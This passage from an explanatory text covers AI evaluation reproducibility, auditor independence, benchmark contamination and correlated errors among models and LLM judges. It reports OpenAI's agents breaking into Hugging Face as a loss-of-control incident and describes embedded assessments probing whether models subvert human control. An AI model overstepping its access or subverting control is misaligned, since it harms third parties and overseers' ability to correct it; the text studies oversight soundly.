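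Asking each question several times makes a model's score more precise, but only up to a point. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of a correct answer varies evenly across questions from 0 to 100%. Asking each question four times instead of once then halves the variance (the square of the standard error). Unlimited repetition would reduce it by only two thirds, because the score would still depend on which questions were chosen. NIST tried more elaborate statistical methods on results from 22 language models and found that these often gave more precise estimates of the uncertainty.

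Reports still often leave out such information. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations, warns that a model's results can differ between two tests by more than the reported gap between two models.

### What to pin, log and repeat

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, an announcement that sought comments on draft guidance until March 2026, says that consistent practices for reproducible AI evaluation are "only beginning to emerge". In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, made up of nine countries and the EU, published further guidance in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires evaluations to be reproducible. It also advises testers to score all answers by the same criteria, but allows them to adapt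 the prompts to each model if they want to measure its best performance. They should then record every change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

What the team has to pin, meaning hold at a fixed version or value, depends on what it wants to reproduce:

| Goal | Pin and log | What counts as a match |
|---|---|---|
| Same output | Weights, software, chip, number format, batch size, temperature, seed | Identical output |
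| Same weights | Training code, dataset version, settings, seeds, software, chips | Identical hash if feasible; otherwise, similar results on ordinary and stress tests |
| Same score | Model version, test set, harness, reasoning setting, number of attempts, scoring rules | A difference within a margin agreed beforehand |
| Same conclusion | The claim and the operational domain | New evidence that supports the same decision |

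Conventional software projects keep a lockfile that lists the exact version of every package. Cesarano and Monperrus propose an equivalent for AI systems that would also record which parts depend on each other, such as a prompt written for one model's output format. With a hosted model, the provider controls the versions, so the customer needs a contract that keeps the old version available. A simple precaution is to send the same few hundred questions every week and investigate if the score changes by more than chance would explain.

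A statistical margin is enough when the claim is about a rate, such as the truck's miss rate. Reconstructing a particular accident or checking that nobody has replaced a file requires exact repetition. A data-cleaning script should also give exactly the same results on the same images, since that step has no good reason to vary.

A margin could have helped in the earlier dispute, where the laboratory counted no misses and the owner counted four. If conditions were the same and four misses occurred in all, the chance that one side would get all of them is 2 × (1/2)⁴, or one in eight, so this split is weak evidence of a real difference. With six misses on one side and none on the other, the chance is about 3%, and the two sides might agree to investigate a split that large. Agents can take a different route on every attempt, so their testers also need to repeat each task.

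### The same conclusion

A reproducible result can still be wrong. If the annotators mislabelled the test images, or the developers also trained on them, every laboratory that uses those images will get the same misleading score.

Making a result repeatable can introduce an error. Miller gives the example of true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between one third and one. At its normal temperature, the model scores 67% on average. At temperature zero, it always gives its more probable answer, so it gets every question right where that chance was above one half, and scores 75%. The temperature-zero score is easier to repeat, but it overstates the accuracy of a product that runs at the normal temperature.

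Testing on new data is more demanding than rerunning the original test, and can reveal differences between models that a rerun would miss. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models that predict pressure inside the eye from people's genes. The models differed in which of several nearly interchangeable genetic markers they used, and all did about equally well on British people from the same population as the training data. Their performance varied much more on people whom the study classed as "non-British", and a model's result in the first group was barely related to its result in the second (a rank correlation of 0.135).

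For the truck, a second team could therefore learn more by collecting its own encounters in another warehouse within the operational domain than by rerunning the laboratory's test ten times. If it finds far more misses than the laboratory did, exact repetition can help find the cause. The team can reproduce the laboratory's original result, then change the images, the lighting and the harness one at a time until the misses appear.

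## Independence of the assessor

A checker is independent of a system if the two share no interests, data or causes of error. A second team that tests the truck's detector in another warehouse may find misses that the first laboratory didn't. But if the supplier picks the warehouse and can end the contract over bad results, the team is less likely to find those misses or report them. An assessor can share interests with a developer in several ways, and each needs its own safeguard.

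### Technical, managerial and financial independence

IEEE 1012 divides an assessor's independence into three kinds. The US National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, part of a study of space shuttle software from the early 1990s, explains what each requires:

- *Technical independence* means that the checkers took no part in development, form their own understanding of the problem, and use their own tools where they can. It prevents shared mistakes. If the laboratory borrows the supplier's harness, and the harness counts a late signal as a detection, the laboratory will repeat the supplier's error. Checkers who have to share a tool should first test the tool itself.
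- *Managerial independence* means that an organisation outside the project decides what to examine, by what methods and when, and which problems to raise. It prevents steering, such as a supplier that sends the laboratory only to well-lit aisles. The checkers should also report to the developers and to senior management at the same time, so that the developers can't soften the news first.
- *Financial independence* means that someone outside the project controls the budget for checking. It prevents a project that is running late from taking the money for something else, or from using the threat of a cut to influence the findings.

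The National Academies also describe four common arrangements, which differ in how much of this independence survives.

| Arrangement | Who does the checking | What independence remains |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | An outside team that reports to a part of the customer's organisation with no direct role in development | All three kinds |
| Modified | A separate company, but the same organisation directs and funds both it and the developers | Some technical and managerial, through separate contracts |
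| Internal | Another team in the developer's own company, under different managers | Some technical and managerial, subject to pressure from colleagues and the need for profit |
| Embedded | A team that works beside the developers, under the same managers | None, strictly speaking |

AI companies now use "embedded" differently, to describe outside assessors who work temporarily inside the company. These assessors still work for their own employer, so they are more independent than the embedded teams in the table, although they face some of the same pressures.

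### NASA's practice

NASA combined two of these arrangements for the shuttle. Companies that wrote the software, such as IBM, had internal teams that checked it under separate managers. Two outside contractors, Intermetrics and Smith Advanced Technology, checked it again, but they reported to NASA at the same level as the developers. Intermetrics concentrated on the software for ascent and descent, and looked at other parts only when the shuttle program considered them urgent. The safety office at Johnson Space Center had managerial independence because it reported to the centre's director rather than to the program, but it wasn't financially independent because part of its money came from the program.

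NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023) describes how the agency's independent assessors work. Before they start, they write a plan that sets the rules of engagement with the project office and the developer, including their right to see proprietary and classified information. They ask whether the software will do what it should, whether it will avoid doing what it shouldn't, and how it will respond under adverse conditions. They track each problem from discovery to closure. At project milestones, they give management their own view of whether the work is ready to move on. If the developers change the software, the assessors review whether their earlier conclusions still hold.

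The depth of this work depends on a risk assessment that considers the software's integrity level. The National Academies associate the classical arrangement with systems that could cause deaths or the loss of a mission. Under IEC 61508, the required assessor also ranges from an independent person at the lowest grade to an independent organisation at the highest. For the truck, a colleague could reasonably check the battery display, but an outside laboratory should check the detector.

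There is some evidence that independent checking works. The US Air Force told the National Academies committee that its independent teams had found errors everyone else would have overlooked, and that their presence alone gave developers a reason to be careful. However, the Air Force was already paying for such teams, and it offered no comparison of similar projects with and without them.

### What an AI developer controls

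An assessor of conventional military software usually works for the customer, who can write access into the contract. The developers of the most capable AI models have millions of customers, few of whom could demand to see a training log. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) reports that most outside assessments still rely on public information and products. When a developer grants more access, it usually negotiates a separate contract each time and can substantially influence the assessment's timing, its scope and what the assessor may publish.

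OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes the company's external laboratory testing as open-ended, with each team using its own methods to reach a claim about a particular capability. This gives the assessors some technical independence. Managerial independence also requires that they choose what to examine, because assessors who are free to choose their methods can still test the wrong things.

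Brundage and colleagues describe four ways in which an accurate finding about one part of a company can mislead people about the whole. The company may control its public model well but give an internal one wider permissions. It may relax a filter or add a tool after the test. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together. The public service may be secure while the stored weights are easy to steal. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the company as a whole, set their own criteria, and change the scope if they find something unexpected.

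Before an assessor publishes a report, the company needs a chance to correct factual errors and to keep dangerous details private. Brundage and colleagues would allow both, but would put the company's objections on record and give its board the full report even if the public sees a redacted one. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. Delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but is harder to justify for a finding that managers ignored a warning, where it may protect only the company's reputation.

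### AI Assurance Levels

Two auditors can both report that they "found no evidence" of a problem, even if one spent three weeks prompting a model and the other spent a year reading internal records. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this difference clear. The API mentioned in the first row is an interface that software uses to send requests to a model.

| Level | Access | Effort | What the auditor still has to assume |
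|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | API access to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; a little private information about that system | Weeks to a few months; about $300,000–600,000 | The company's statements are largely true |
| AAL-2, moderate | Partial access to the internals of key systems; samples of training logs and data; safety documents; staff in several departments | Months at least; perhaps $1 million or more | The samples are typical, and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone |
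| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models and training data; relevant internal messages; any relevant employee; authority to examine anything | Several years; several million dollars a year | The monitoring works, at least one auditor is honest and competent, and nobody has tampered with the hardware supply |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records of all computing; hardware inspections; visits at short notice | Continuous, by several separately chosen teams; several million dollars a year | Nobody has a completely new method of evasion, and well-studied cryptography is sound |

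An AAL-1 audit can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documents. It can't show whether staff follow those documents. At AAL-2, auditors repeat some of the company's own tests, interview staff, and confirm that the model they examined is the one in use, as the hash of the weights does in the truck example. An AAL-3 audit could expose most concealment. AAL-4 is for situations where even a determined cheater must not succeed, such as an AI agreement between the United States and China.

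Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought that AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if large investments began soon. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

Higher assurance levels also require auditors to be more independent. AAL-1 requires little more than disclosure of conflicts of interest. AAL-2 adds waiting periods for people who move between the company and the auditor, and AAL-3 requires someone other than the company to fund the audit. This keeps basic audits cheap, but it leaves protection weakest at AAL-1, where auditors rely most on the company's word and outsiders have the least evidence to detect a generous judgement.

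Some of the people who wrote the scheme also have an interest in its adoption. They work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI models and would probably get more work if companies used the scheme. The distinctions in the table are still useful because they let a reader ask what the assessor took on trust in a favourable report.

### Distance and access

The Air Force told the National Academies that the further a checking team was from the developers, the later the developers received its findings. A team inside the company already knows the system, so it works faster and costs less. But it also faces pressure from colleagues and may go along with a bad group decision without noticing.

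With AI, an assessor that stays at a distance can miss the relevant events. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the final version of a model, shortly before release, couldn't have caught problems such as OpenAI's agents breaking into the software company Hugging Face in July, because these arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may come from a company's internal use of a model before anyone outside has seen it. These risks also depend on procedures, such as whether the company monitors all its agents, which evaluators can't examine by prompting a finished product. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees. It sells evaluations, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument about timing is convincing.

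Deeper access creates risks for the developer, since an assessor could leak trade secrets or let someone steal the weights. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from company mergers, in which a small "clean team" examines confidential records in a closed environment and takes no part in decisions where the knowledge would create a conflict. Assessors could also work at the developer's offices or on monitored laptops.

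The environment has to protect the auditor's secrets too, because a company that sees the test questions can train its model to answer them. OpenMined's PySyft software lets two parties run a test without either seeing the other's material. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried it, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

An auditor also needs a way to respond when a company refuses access. In financial auditing, a company that withholds records without a good reason may receive a qualified opinion or no opinion at all. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw similar adverse inferences when a company withholds access without a good reason. This would give companies a reason to cooperate, if the auditor is free to publish the refusal.

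### Who pays the auditor

Companies have long chosen and paid their own financial auditors. Brundage and colleagues note that letting companies choose their auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries. A fee that doesn't depend on the result is only a partial remedy, because the auditor may still want next year's contract. In AI, the auditor may also want continued access to the models, which is valuable to a research organisation even if it isn't paid.

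The best-known failure of auditor independence involved Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after years of misleading accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also sold it consulting services. Congress responded by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors and can punish them. Financial auditors now face restrictions on consulting for the companies they audit, and rules commonly treat a client as a threat to an audit firm's independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. Brundage and colleagues also cite research showing that audits improve when the lead auditor has to sign the findings personally, and other work suggesting that publishing the terms of the audit may help.

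The lessons of financial auditing only partly carry over to frontier AI. Financial auditors apply detailed accounting rules, so an inspector can later check whether they applied them properly. There are no comparable agreed criteria for frontier AI, so a lenient auditor would be harder to catch. There are also so few leading AI companies that a specialist auditor could hardly avoid getting more than 15% of its income from one of them.

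Pooled funding would break the most direct financial link between supplier and assessor. Truck suppliers, for example, could each pay a small fee per truck into a common fund, whose managers would assign each supplier a laboratory. No supplier could then reward a lenient laboratory with more work. But the managers would gain considerable influence, and the supplier would still control access to the detector. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 on alternatives to payment by the company.

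They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that would accredit auditors, with separate qualifications for specialities, and could withdraw those qualifications. This could help buyers recognise an incompetent auditor, but the accrediting body needs standards to judge auditors against. If it writes them too early, it may lock in methods that don't work well.

Rotating auditors limits how close an auditor and a client can become. US rules require the lead partner on a public company's audit to hand over the role after five years. But each change loses knowledge of the client, which is a serious drawback when it takes months to understand how a company trains its models. Because so few people are qualified to audit AI systems, rotation might only pass the work between two or three groups.

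The shortage of experts also makes personal conflicts of interest hard to avoid, since many experts own shares in AI companies or used to work for one. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but would still let recent employees help as subcontractors on a narrow technical task. They acknowledge that a lead auditor could end up leading in name only while a subcontractor does the real work, and see personal signatures as one safeguard.

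### Laws and pledges

At the end of 2026, most outside assessment of frontier AI was still voluntary. California's SB 53, in force since January, requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but it doesn't require them to hire any. In November, the state sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

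The EU's AI Act relies heavily on self-assessment, even for high-risk systems. It requires an outside assessor, called a notified body, for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already need one under other EU laws, such as many medical devices. A notified body must be independent of the provider, but the provider normally chooses and pays it. These duties take effect in 2027 and 2028, when the postponed high-risk rules start to apply. For the most capable general-purpose models, the EU's voluntary code of practice calls for independent external evaluators, with exceptions such as when a developer has searched for a qualified one and found none.

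The main US commitments came within three weeks of each other. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which committed the company to accepting embedded evaluators. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that his company would follow. He promised evaluators "employee-like access". On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press article "Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development" (September 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

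A voluntary commitment can still be useful, because outsiders can compare what a company promised with what it did. But the company decides what "employee-like" means, and an assessor who disagrees can't appeal to anyone.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, for which OpenAI had let METR and another outside group examine internal records.

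The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes the three researchers. Korbak said that he had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, and that a manager told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. He received no details and nothing in writing, and believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking. Balesni said OpenAI told him that he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said the dismissals would teach other employees that raising concerns or working closely with outsiders could get them fired.

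OpenAI rejected this account. In a statement on 9 October (reproduced in Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*), its research leaders said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. They said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described in an open letter, and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They also said the company was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

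The statement didn't describe the breach, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. That didn't clearly happen, since OpenAI named METR as one of its assessors in November.

Whoever is right, the dispute matters for assessment because employees know things an assessor may not think to ask about, such as which logs are incomplete and which warnings a manager ignored. If employees can't tell what counts as helping an assessor and what counts as mishandling information, cautious ones will say very little. SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the authorities or to suitable people inside the company, but it doesn't clearly cover conversations with an outside assessor. A written rule on what staff may discuss with assessors would protect both the staff and the company's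 secrets.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first embedded assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can provoke this behaviour, whether it has occurred during internal use, and whether anyone would detect the reasoning behind it.

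METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire studies what happens inside models, and its findings will mainly go to OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks like contract work. That seems fair, because although Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, helping a developer debug its training is closer to consulting than to auditing.

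The assessors' access is substantial by earlier standards. OpenAI says that, depending on the task, they can see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring records. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can often approve the members of the assessment teams and choose which employees the teams talk to. It also reports that METR's assessment is narrower than the one METR had proposed. Mother Jones discloses a conflict of interest, as its parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

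Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes similar criticism from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. She said only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors could ask to speak to employees who weren't on the approved list.

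The rules on publication are more favourable to Apollo. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two reports, even if it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but can't ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it by other means. This could prevent an employee's offhand mistake from becoming a published finding, but it also lets OpenAI hold back testimony that Apollo can't confirm elsewhere. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

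By early December, Apollo was complaining about the limits. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI treated the task as covering "one part of one model's training". It also reports that Apollo said these limits were too narrow for a credible embedded assessment, and that Transluce said its access fell short of an employee's. EconoTimes is a minor outlet, but its account is consistent with the terms that Apollo and OpenAI published in November.

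The pilot is hard to place on the scale of assurance levels. Four months of access to source code and unreleased models looks like AAL-2. But auditors at that level assume that the parts they sample are typical of the rest, and they have little reason to assume this if OpenAI chose the sample.

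## Independence of test data and of backup systems

Even an assessor with no conflict of interest can badly misjudge the truck's risk. The test images may be too similar to the training images, and the laser stop may fail when the camera does.

### How test data leak into training

A network with millions of weights can come close to memorising its training images. At the extreme, a program that stored every training image with its label would score 100% on those images and be useless on any other. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Verification of the learned model* therefore requires that no example appear in both the training data and the test data.

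Test data can depend on training data even when the two sets share no files. Suppose the truck's camera takes 20 frames a second, so a three-second encounter produces 60 nearly identical images. If the team shuffles all its frames and sets aside a tenth for testing, about 99% of the test frames will have an immediate neighbour in the training data. The team should instead put all the frames from an encounter in the same set. It should also search for stray copies. Comparing hashes will miss some of them, because a resized copy has a different hash.

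Repeated images of the same people cause a similar problem. If the images show only 40 workers, the network may learn to pick out their particular jackets, and a test on new encounters with the same workers won't reveal this. All the images of one worker should therefore go in the same set. A supplier that wants to claim the detector works in new warehouses should also keep all images from some warehouses out of training.

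A supplier can also fit a detector to the test set without training on it. A detector that only just fails the requirement still has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 encounters with no misses. If the supplier tries 20 such detectors and their misses are unrelated, the chance that at least one has no misses is 64%. The supplier may honestly believe that this detector is better than the others. The supplier should therefore make design choices on separate development data and use the final test set only once. If the detector fails, the next attempt needs new test data.

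Researchers have reused some public test sets for years, so scores on them might be badly inflated. To check this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for two well-known image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They followed the original procedures as closely as they could and ran existing models on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

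The details suggest that repeated tuning did not cause this drop. If researchers had mainly been fitting their models to the old test images, the newer models should have lost the most accuracy. Instead, improvements on the old tests went with even larger improvements on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder. Their study is reassuring about tuning, but it gives less reason to trust the scores, since a careful attempt to repeat the same procedure still changed them by more than 10 points.

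### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

Public tests have a further problem when developers train models on internet text, which may contain the answers. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies widely used to measure coding ability. Each problem comes from a bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write a change that passes tests it can't see.

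OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems, which the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a function name that the problem description didn't mention. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

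The figure of 59.4% applies only to the problems the auditors checked, which they chose because a model often failed them. But the audit still found 82 flawed problems, or about 16% of the full set of 500. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%.

OpenAI had also noticed that its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model mentioned in its written reasoning the software release that had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about every problem. Each of the three could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the description for some problems. Google's model did both for one problem when given only the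 problem's identifier.

The questioning shows that the models had seen some of the problems in training, but not how many points this added to their scores. GPT-5 also had the answers and might have given hints, although OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for such hints. Contamination and flawed tests make each other worse, because a model that remembers the original fix can pass a test that rejects other correct solutions.

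OpenAI now favours problems that experts write privately. This makes leaks less likely, but outsiders can't inspect a secret test for flaws like the ones the auditors found.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

The truck's safety case assumes that the camera and the laser stop fail independently. This is often reasonable for parts that wear out, because one worn bearing doesn't normally wear out another. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that independence can't automatically be assumed for software, which fails because of design mistakes.

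Some engineers had hoped that it would. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system takes the majority answer. In 1986, Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reported the best-known test of this idea. (This is the same Leveson who later criticised safety cases.)

Knight and Leveson asked students at two American universities to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it was accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 finished programs on a million more random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

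The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, including two cases where eight failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases.

The common faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all involved programs from both universities, so the programmers' different backgrounds didn't prevent them. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They conclude that N-version programming may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it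 is useless. They also caution that they tested one small problem and that most of their programmers had little professional experience.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used the original specification and obtained 48 acceptable programs in three programming languages. At least two programs failed on 429 of a million cases, compared with an expected 115. Changing the language made little difference. Shape of Code counted between 424 and 426 such cases within each language, so nearly all of the 429 cases made at least two programs fail in every language.

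Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried every group of three programs and found that the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. If the programs had failed independently, the average would have been below one. About two thirds of the groups never failed, so a team that tested one of these could easily conclude that its programs were independent.

### The effect of correlation on the truck

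Let *p* be the probability that the camera misses a person in a path conflict, and *q* the probability that the laser stop fails. The probability that both fail is

*pq* + *r* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

where *r* is the correlation between the two failures. If they are independent, *r* is zero and only *pq* remains. The square root comes from the definition of correlation, which divides the excess of joint failures over *pq* by the spread of each kind of failure.

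For the truck's invented figures, *p* is 0.001 and *q* is 0.01, so *pq* is 0.00001. With *r* = 0.1, the second term is about 0.00031, and the total is about 0.00032. At 100 conflicts a year, the truck would hit someone once every 31 years instead of once every 1,000.

| Correlation *r* | Chance that the laser stop fails when the camera misses | Truck-years per collision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1,000 |
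| 0.01 | 4% | 240 |
| 0.1 | 32% | 31 |
| 0.31 (the maximum here) | 100% | 10 |

A correlation of 0.1 is about a third of the maximum possible with these failure rates. For the fleet of 50 trucks, it would mean a collision about every seven months instead of every 20 years. If the engineers improved the components but *r* stayed at 0.1, they would have to make *pq* about 1,000 times smaller to get back to the original target.

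This can happen even if the camera and the laser don't affect each other. Suppose that 1 conflict in 100 takes place in thick dust, and that the camera misses 10% of the people there and none elsewhere. Its overall miss rate is then still 1 in 1,000. If the laser stop fails in a third of the dusty conflicts, both fail in about 0.00033 of all conflicts, even though their failures in dust are independent of each other. Someone who tested the two devices separately would find nothing wrong with their average failure rates.

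### Shared errors among language models

A language model is less useful for catching another model's mistakes if it makes the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, while random choices among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. On another, with 349 models, they gave the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

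Models from the same company made more similar errors, as did models with the same basic design. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company and design. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend among 130 models, using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Buying the best model from each of several companies may therefore add less independence than it seems to.

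Some of this agreement could come from tempting wrong options or from mistakes in the answer key. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied numerical estimates instead of multiple-choice answers and found that models still tended to err in the same direction on the same questions. Removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers made little difference.

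### Models as judges

A judge is a language model that grades the output of other models. Developers use judges because human graders are slow and expensive. A company may use the grades to decide which model to release or what to train the next one to do.

Kim and colleagues tested judges that used their own answers as the answer key. These judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own, and understated the accuracy of stronger models, because they marked some correct answers as wrong.

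Goel and colleagues found a related bias in a study of nine judges and 39 other models. Judges generally gave higher grades to models whose errors resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, one judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct, but on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Excluding models from the judge's own company may therefore not make a comparison fair, although the correlation doesn't prove that similarity caused the higher grades.

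The same thing could happen with the truck's test data. Suppose the supplier uses an image model to mark the people in the test encounters, and the model overlooks half the people the detector misses. The test would then count only half the misses, and a detector that missed 1 person in 600 would appear to meet the requirement.

A panel of judges is a partial remedy. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *r*, their votes contain roughly as much information as

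*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent votes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, the correlation was 0.56, so these three judges were worth about 1.4. They were individually right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

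Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine models from seven families were worth only about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The answer counted as correct was the one most of 100 people had chosen, so some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. Still, the panel did hardly better than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time.

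More independence doesn't always improve a panel, because the more independent judges may be less accurate. Hossain and colleagues added five weaker, openly available models to six leading ones, which raised the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8. On one dataset, the larger panel was right 91.5% of the time, but the three leading models from different companies had reached 93.3% without the weaker models.

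### Remedies and their limits

The laser stop is a sensible backup for the camera because it uses a different sensor and has no learned parts. Dim light, for example, doesn't affect it. But the two may share a power supply, and they certainly share the brakes. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. They note that hardware designers look for such common causes and design them out, and suggest that software may need something similar. The engineers could fit separate power supplies and make the truck slow down when the air is dusty.

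Training a second detector on different data should also help, unless both datasets contain few kneeling people. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of model affected failure independence much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt did. Even so, a vote of five AI-written programs achieved only 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when the same model wrote all five.

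Using a different method doesn't guarantee independent errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of AI judge and found that they still tended to be wrong on the same examples. A better check on a judge is a set of examples that people have graded carefully. Kim and colleagues recommend using such a set to calibrate each combination of judge and model. The set has to be large enough to include the rare errors that matter, and the people who grade it can have blind spots too.

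Engineers can also treat disagreement between programs as a warning instead of taking a vote. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. This works well where stopping is safe, but it doesn't help when both programs make the same mistake.

The engineers could measure the correlation directly, but this takes a lot of data when failures are rare. If *r* were 0.1, they would need about 9,200 conflicts to have a 95% chance of seeing the camera and the laser stop fail together at least once. The 50 trucks would encounter that many in just under two years. But to show with the same confidence that the trucks have no more than one collision per 1,000 truck-years, the engineers would need about 300,000 conflicts without a joint failure, which would take the fleet 60 years. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility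 of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify the assumption of independence for the most demanding safety targets.

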